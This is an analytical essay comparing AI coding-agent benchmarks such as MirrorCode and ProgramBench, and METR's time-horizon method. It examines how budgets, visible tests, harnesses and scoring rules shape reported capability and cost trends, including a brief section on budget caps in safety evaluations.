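Visible tests probably matter most. An agent can use them to see which behaviour counts, and the tool to check whether its work is finished. If the hidden tests resemble the visible ones, an agent that fixes every visible failure has done most of what the hidden tests require. But nobody has published results for the same programs with and without visible tests, or with the test files but not the tool. The gains from Program-Agent's review rounds suggest that feedback helps, but this evidence is indirect because that agent made its own comparisons and each extra round also gave it more time to work.

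MirrorCode's language rule should make the benchmark harder. It is the only difference that Yang and colleagues tested separately, by rerunning ProgramBench with the original program's language forbidden. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 passed noticeably fewer tests, the three GPT models each gained 4.2 points, and the other models' scores barely changed. Agents could still choose any other language, and about half the runs used Python, so the test only approximates MirrorCode's rule. Still, it suggests that the gap for Opus 4.7 would be even wider if MirrorCode let agents choose the language.

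ProgramBench's largest programs are far larger than MirrorCode's, and size matters. Yang and colleagues rated difficulty by lines of code and number of dependencies. Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of tests on the 28 easiest tasks and 25.0% on the 29 hardest. But size alone can't explain a score of zero, because Opus 4.7 would have scored about 8% if it had solved the 28 easiest tasks at its MirrorCode rate and failed all the others.

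The number of tests is an even less likely explanation. Opus 4.7's version of gotree did not count as solved because it failed one of 2,001 tests, but the median ProgramBench task has only 770 tests, and a longer suite would not by itself lower the share of tests passed.

The two teams also chose their programs differently. Yang and colleagues write that the developers of an early version of MirrorCode hand-picked programs that a person could feasibly rebuild under similar conditions. ProgramBench treats the original program as the complete specification, so its tests can cover anything the program does consistently. The argument for this is that an agent can discover any output by running the same command. But the agent has to think of the command, and a single test of obscure behaviour can prevent a full solve. If one test in 1,000 covered something no agent would think to try, 54% of 770-test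 suites would contain at least one such test.

Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented options or commands. Critics have since pointed out that the tests for seqtk, a sequence-processing tool, cover two commands missing from the documentation that agents receive. Unfair tests could therefore have prevented some full solves, but they would have to be very common to explain why Opus 4.7 failed half the tests on an average task.

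Compaction should help on long MirrorCode runs. ProgramBench runs often outgrow a 256,000-token context window, so Yang, Bao and colleagues chose Claude Code, which has compaction, over mini-SWE-agent as their starting harness. Compaction probably mattered less for Opus 4.7, which usually submitted after about a hundred calls.

Spending differed greatly between the two benchmarks. All 200 of Opus 4.7's ProgramBench runs cost about $760, only three times as much as its gotree run. But ProgramBench had no dollar cap, and Opus 4.7 stopped on its own. Opus 4.6 spent three times as much per task as Opus 4.7, and Sonnet 4.6 seven times as much, but neither solved a task. The spending gap also partly results from the other differences between the benchmarks, because an agent that can see failing tests has a reason to keep working.

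Budget alone therefore cannot explain the gap. Visible tests, the choice of programs and the harness could each account for some of it, and these advantages may only have their full effect with a larger budget. These causes cannot be separated using the two published scores, because almost every test condition differed.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cheap first step would be to run MirrorCode's programs under ProgramBench's conditions. Epoch AI has released 22 of the 25 programs and its harness. Evaluators could give Opus 4.7 three attempts at each of the 22 in mini-SWE-agent, with no visible tests and a six-hour limit. If each run cost the same as its ProgramBench runs did, the test would cost about $250. If Opus 4.7 still solved around half the programs, the gap between the benchmarks' results would come mainly from the programs and their tests. If it solved almost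 none, the gap would come mainly from the run conditions.

A crossed experiment would then show which conditions matter. It would take programs of similar size from both benchmarks and vary three things independently:

- Feedback, with either the visible tests and the tool that runs them, or neither.
- The harness, either mini-SWE-agent or MirrorCode's.
- The limits, either 1,000 steps and six hours, or 10 billion tokens and seven days.

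This gives eight combinations. Testing each combination three times on each of 20 programs would take 480 runs. The total would be about $1,800 at Opus 4.7's average cost per ProgramBench run, and about $120,000 at the cost of the gotree run.

Changing one condition at a time would take fewer runs but could give the wrong answer. Suppose Opus 4.7 solves nothing without feedback under either limit, but with feedback solves 20% of programs in six hours and 55% in seven days. An evaluator who raised only the limit would conclude that budget makes no difference. Adding only feedback would show a gain of 20 points but miss the other 35, which require both changes.

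Scores should count only tests that stay hidden in all eight combinations. Otherwise, agents with feedback would get credit for tests they had already seen. Each program should be written in the same language in every combination, and the logs should record why each run ended. Separating the effect of the visible tests from that of the tool would require a third level of feedback, in which the agent gets the test files but has to write its own script to run them.

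### Later scores and ProgramBench Vetted

Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced on 12 May, six days after the paper's date, that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It solved the task at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. In an interview with Snorkel AI, John Yang, another creator, identified the task as cmatrix. One task is 0.5% of the benchmark. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 also did better than Opus 4.7 on every measure.

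Since then, progress has mainly been in partial scores. By October 2026, GPT-5.5 passed around 70% of tests with the best harnesses. But Program-Agent's results with Qwen and DeepSeek show that full solves can remain very rare even as partial scores rise. These studies used GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and several open-weight models, so they are a poor guide to how many tasks newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra would solve.

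Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench*, a database of published attempts, has test scores and complete logs for 12 models in 15 sets of runs. Researchers could use these logs to study when agents stop, without paying for new runs. They could count how many agents submitted while their own comparisons still showed differences, and how many found no differences because they tried too few inputs.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* addresses task quality. Vetto audited the original benchmark and built a set of 50 tasks with stricter checks. Up to 15 agents, based on five models, independently write tests for each program, and a later stage removes duplicate tests. AI judges look for faulty builds, leaked source code, weak tests and ways to cheat. Other agents repair what they can, and human reviewers handle unclear cases and make the final decisions.

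Removing duplicate tests mostly affects partial credit. If ten tests check the same help message, a program that gets the message right gets credit for all ten. Removing the duplicates should have little effect on full solves, since a program that passes one copy of a test will usually pass the others. Removing an unfair test, however, barely changes the share of tests passed but can turn a failure into a solve.

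Vetto runs its tasks in ProgramBench's default mini-SWE-agent configuration, so the two benchmarks use the same harness with different tasks. That makes the new benchmark more useful than MirrorCode for judging whether unfair tests kept ProgramBench's scores low. But a higher solve rate on Vetto's 50 tasks could also mean the programs are easier. To rule that out, researchers could apply the same checks to the original 200 tasks and regrade the programs agents already submitted.

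## What the results can say about capability trends

A benchmark score can rise over time because newer models are better, evaluators allow larger budgets, or both. The hypothetical solve rates below show how to tell these causes apart. The tasks and harness are the same throughout.

| | $5 per task | $500 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | 20% | 60% |

Suppose an evaluator tested the old model with $5 per task last year and tests the new one with $500 this year. The published score rises from 10% to 60%. With the same budget, the new model is 10 points better than the old one at $5 per task and 45 points better at $500, so readers who credit all 50 points to the model would overstate its improvement.

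The better model alone adds 10 points, and the larger budget alone adds 5. The other 35 points appear only when both change, because the old model can't do much with $500, so the 50-point gain can't be divided cleanly between model and budget. Finding this out requires results for both models at both budgets, but a comparison of last year's score with this year's includes only two of those four results.

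Real models show a similar interaction. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT with the same harness and token limits. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

The team also split the gains between generations into three parts: the share of tasks a model solved in at least two separate runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many output tokens it used on them. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. Much of the progress therefore came from tasks that earlier models could not solve reliably, which is the kind a low cap is most likely to hide.

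### Older models on MirrorCode

Running older models on a new benchmark provides the scores needed to compare them with newer models. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode, completing only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Opus 4.7 scored 56% at the June 2026 launch. If the older models had the same token limits, the difference cannot be due to a higher limit.

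Runs under the same cap can still cost different amounts. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. More spending might therefore explain part of any gain by GPT-5.5 over GPT-5, but it can't explain a gain by Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.1. Epoch AI could test this for the GPT models by cutting off GPT-5.5's logs at the point where its cost reaches GPT-5's.

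Token prices may account for most of these cost changes. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, three times its prices for Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7 would show the same threefold saving even if it used just as many tokens. GPT-5.5's input price of $5 is four times GPT-5's $1.25. The opposite cost trends could therefore reflect the companies' pricing more than how much work the models did. Token counts for all four models would show whether this is the case.

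Epoch AI has dropped the small programs from MirrorCode and changed the languages and limits since the 56% result, so scores on the current leaderboard are not directly comparable with it.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of programs could matter. All the models tested at the launch reliably rebuilt the ten small programs. If every program counted equally and Opus 4.7 always rebuilt those ten, its 56% score would amount to 14 of the 25 programs, including four of the other 15. The same performance would score 27% on the leaderboard's programs. Plotting the two figures on one chart would therefore suggest a drop in ability when only the set of programs had changed.

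Epoch AI calls the leaderboard version "MirrorCode (ML, +Private, 2L)" because it covers medium and large programs, including private test programs, in two languages. This label makes accidental comparisons with other versions less likely. But it leaves out the token and time limits, so it would stay the same if either changed.

### Limits and rules that change partway

Entries on the same leaderboard can also have different budgets. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about how large software projects work, which an agent answers by running the software and tracing its behaviour through the code. On 28 July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models such as Muse Spark and GLM 5.2, to give them more room to explore. If the agent rereads its full context at every step, a 500-step run reads about four times as many tokens as a 250-step run.

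The higher limit makes sense for finding out what new models can do, but it weakens comparisons with models that had a 250-step limit. The effect depends on how many new runs went past step 250. If hardly any did, the old and new scores are still comparable. Otherwise, Scale Labs could rerun one or two older models with a 500-step limit.

Submission rules can affect scores more than token limits do. When McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and counted any correct submission, the solve rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 14.4 points higher than on first submissions alone. Nearly doubling the usual token limit added 0.3 points. If a benchmark began allowing repeated submissions between two model releases, scores could therefore jump sharply even if the two models were equally capable.

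### Best result, fixed cost and fixed result

Claims about progress usually describe one of three trends:

- The best result at any cost, which is the highest score that any system has reached by a given date.
- The result at a fixed cost, such as the best score available for $10 per task.
- The cost of a fixed result, such as the lowest price of a 70% score.

The highest score on a budget curve, the score at a fixed budget, and the budget needed to reach a chosen score can change at very different rates.

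The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale and is often used to show the best result. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so part of the faster rise may come from using more tokens per question, but the index cannot show how much.

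The best scores for building web applications have also risen quickly. In March, the top score on *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of building such applications from scratch, was 61.8%, from GPT-5.3-Codex at $11.91 per application. By 11 November, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 93.8% at $22.13. The best score rose by 32 points and its cost by 86%, while the average time fell from 76 minutes to 41. The improvement therefore coincided with heavier use of resources only if resources are measured in dollars rather than minutes. The benchmark's version may also have changed between the two dates, and these results don't show what Fable 5.2 would score at $12 per application.

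In March, models that cost more did not reliably score higher. GLM-5 cost $40.27 per application and scored 23.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $8.69 and scored 57.6%. This is another reason not to attribute Fable 5.2's lead to its higher cost.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall within weeks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task on a coding test from the software company Cursor, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier, scored 70.5% at $17.32. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports an even clearer improvement on Frontier-Bench, where Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score at a lower cost per task.

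This trend also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach about the same score on a general index. But each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the total cost was higher.

Some published costs are incomplete. Snorkel AI (2026) counts only output tokens, although input often makes up most of the cost in long runs. It lists the open model MiniMax M3 at 21.1% for $0.09 per task and Opus 4.7 at 18.1% for $2.53, a 28-fold difference in cost. With input included, the ratio could be quite different.

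ViBench 2.0 has the strongest evidence of a gain that does not depend on a larger budget. Catasta reports that across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The cost per working product therefore fell at least 35-fold. That figure is very rough, because the comparison uses only the eight public products and the 3% success rate may come from just one or two working builds. Cheaper tokens could explain the lower cost per build but not the higher success rate.

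Strict scoring makes this rise look especially steep. If failures were spread at random, raising the pass rate per test plan from 90% to 98%, a fivefold drop in failures, would raise the share of fully working products from about 3% to 52%, which is nearly the whole increase. The change is large by either measure, but the score cannot keep rising as fast as it did from 3% to 53%, which matters for anyone extending the curve into the future.

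### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, runs the agent on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that each model made about eight attempts per task.

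The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives 50%. Take an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 1. It succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent is dependable on all shorter tasks, or that it can work for only four hours.

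Estimates from March 2026 put the horizon at about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 estimate is close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR warns that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

METR's suite has few long tasks. If an agent passes nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. MirrorCode's programs are long enough, but they differ too much from the existing tasks to fit neatly into the same series.

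Changes to the tasks and the statistics have changed the estimated trend. When METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new figure is barely inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. Over the full period since 2019, the doubling time is about 196 days in both versions.

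In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%. METR also found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Errors of this size are small compared with a doubling every few months, but they matter when comparing models with similar horizons.

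The estimate also depends on the budget, though less obviously. METR tries to give agents enough tokens for their performance to level off, so the time-horizon trend describes the best result available from each model, regardless of cost.

### Toby Ord's question about cost

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that a trend of this kind could hide rapidly growing costs. He proposed tracking an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the hours the task takes a person. If horizons and total costs both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If total costs grow faster than horizons, the hourly cost rises and agents become less competitive with people, even as they manage longer tasks.

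Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. If H(c) is the horizon an agent reaches by spending c, its hourly cost is c/H(c). Ord calls the point where this cost is lowest the agent's sweet spot. There, 1% more spending extends the horizon by 1%. Beyond it, each extra hour costs more. He places the saturation point where extending the horizon by 1% requires 10% more spending, and acknowledges that the 10% figure is somewhat arbitrary.

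Costs rose steeply between these points. Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour at its sweet spot and $13 per hour where its plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the latter being about what human engineers cost in METR's data. Per task, GPT-5 cost roughly $10 and $240, so a task less than three times as long was about 25 times as expensive.

OpenAI's o3 was even more expensive, at $350 per hour for tasks of an hour and a half, or $525 per attempt. At the 50% horizon, only half of the attempts succeed, so each success would cost $1,050 even if checking the results were free. That is nearly six times as much as paying a person.

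Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind the METR trend. He cautions that the chart includes few models and that the OpenAI costs may be several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated them from the prices of an earlier model, o1. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, so his analysis shows a pattern across models more than a trend over time.

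For some work, value may be growing as fast as cost. A customer may accept a higher hourly cost for a program that takes a team a month, because it can be worth far more than many separate hour-long fixes. Benchmarks provide no evidence of this because they have no customers.

Falling costs for a given result are a better answer to part of the worry. Opus 4.7's version of gotree cost $251, or roughly $0.40 to $3 per estimated hour of human work, far below the $120 that Ord found for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. This was a single near-success on a task with unusually good feedback, so it can't refute the general claim, but it shows that a much longer task doesn't necessarily cost more per hour.

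Cheaper tokens may do less for very long tasks than better reliability. Suppose that an agent's chance of success halves with every h hours of task length, that an attempt costs c dollars per human hour, and that a person costs w. The agent's expected cost per success on a task of t hours is ct × 2^(t/h), so it is cheaper than a person only while

t < h × log₂(w/c).

With h at 4 hours, c at $1 and w at $120, the limit is about 28 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises the limit to 41 hours, while doubling h raises it to 55. The model assumes that every failure wastes a whole attempt and that recognising a success costs nothing. The first assumption is false for agents that save their files and repair mistakes, so their limit would be higher.

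METR has since introduced another measure for the same question, the expenditure horizon, which is the spending level at which agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder reports that individual models reached expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars on NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model faster, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the project. METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the result applies to agents from before the summer of 2026. Agents could be cheaper than people for a small share of such a project and still be a poor way to do all of it.

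### Efficiency over time in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tracked both efficiency and final results for 20 models released since 2023. Its eight tasks are drawn from AI research and include selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

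The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. If their final scores differ, the multiplier is based on the lower score, and the side with that score is counted as taking its full 40 hours.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The final score, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The same runs therefore support claims of both sharp acceleration and steady progress, depending on whether one looks at the budget needed for a fixed result or the result at a fixed budget.

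Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. For example, an expert might reach half of their final score after 2 hours, 90% after 20 and 100% after 40. A model that reaches half of the expert's final score gets a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05, while one that reaches 90% gets 0.5. The second model's score is 1.8 times as high, but its multiplier is ten times as high. As models approach the range where the expert's score rises slowly, small improvements in score produce large savings in computing time. Those savings are valuable to a company with too few processors, but they do not mean that results are improving at the same pace.

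The computing limit also excludes the tokens the model uses to plan its experiments. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. At the recent rate of progress between models, a 38% gain equals about 1.4 months of progress. The uncertainty range includes no gain, but if the effect is real, some of the apparent improvement in model efficiency could come from larger token budgets.

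Costs on TasteVal are low enough to leave room for such increases. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the processor, and an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. In preliminary experiments, a small change to the harness made better use of prompt caching and cut the cost of the model under test about fivefold, with no change in performance. A chart of dollars per run would have shown this as a sudden gain in efficiency.

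### Low budgets in safety evaluations

A buyer who underestimates a model misses a chance to save money, but a safety evaluator who does so may overlook a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. A low score gives little reassurance if the runs ended because they hit a budget cap, since an attacker may be willing to spend much more than the evaluator did.

The error can grow as models improve. In the invented table at the start of this section, the $5 test understates the old model's ability by 5 points and the new one's by 40. McFadyen and colleagues warn that real tests with fixed budgets can increasingly understate newer models' ability. On 71 cybersecurity tasks, the scores of all ten models they examined were still rising at 50 million tokens. They recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range.

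A levelled-off curve can also mislead. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 stages, and two of the five models tested on it stopped improving before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have stopped because it lacked the necessary skill. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of the stages, so it had little room to improve. Each plateau describes one model in one harness, and the model might have gone further with better tools or a different division of the budget.

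Safety evaluators also have reason to count successes differently. An attacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, so counting a run as successful if any attempt succeeds is a fair way to measure the danger. A patient asking for medical advice gets no such signal. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Using the same rule for both would either understate the danger of attacks or overstate the usefulness of medical advice.

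Testing only with very large budgets would also leave a gap, because it would show what a government or a well-funded criminal group might achieve but not what almost anyone could achieve with little money. A dangerous ability that costs $5 to use calls for different precautions than one that costs $50,000.

### Unclear goals, maintenance and practical use

Most of the benchmarks behind these trends give agents an unusually clear goal. On an ordinary project, the customer may not know what they want until they have seen a first version, and the agent has to notice when a request is ambiguous and ask for clarification.

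TasteVal has some direct evidence on the effect of unclear goals. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks so that the model did not know how its work would be scored and could not check its progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. If the falls are real, clear scoring raised both models' performance by a similar proportion, so the trend might look much the same on vaguer tasks, but two models are too few to establish that.

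ViBench 2.0 comes closer to testing how agents handle changing requirements, because its products grow through a series of feature requests. An agent that writes tangled code early on may struggle with the later requests. But the tests check only how the finished product behaves, not whether another programmer could understand the code or safely change it a year later. Scale Labs plans a separate SWE Atlas leaderboard for restructuring code to make it easier to read and maintain. Trends in restructuring code could differ considerably from trends in passing tests.

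A benchmark task can also be difficult without being worth much money. The programs in MirrorCode already exist, and most of them are free, so almost nobody needs a second version of gotree. A new version is valuable as evidence that agents can build programs of that size. Estimating economic value would require following real projects.

A useful result may still be too slow or unreliable for wide use at first. Suppose that a run like MirrorCode's $2,600 one succeeds a third of the time. A company would pay an average of $7,800 per success and, if it ran the attempts one after another, wait an average of 57 days. It would also need tests good enough to show which attempt had worked. Some buyers would accept this, especially if they couldn't hire anyone to do the job. Most would wait for the cost to fall, and the halving between Fable 5 and Opus 5 suggests that the wait could be short for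 some kinds of work.
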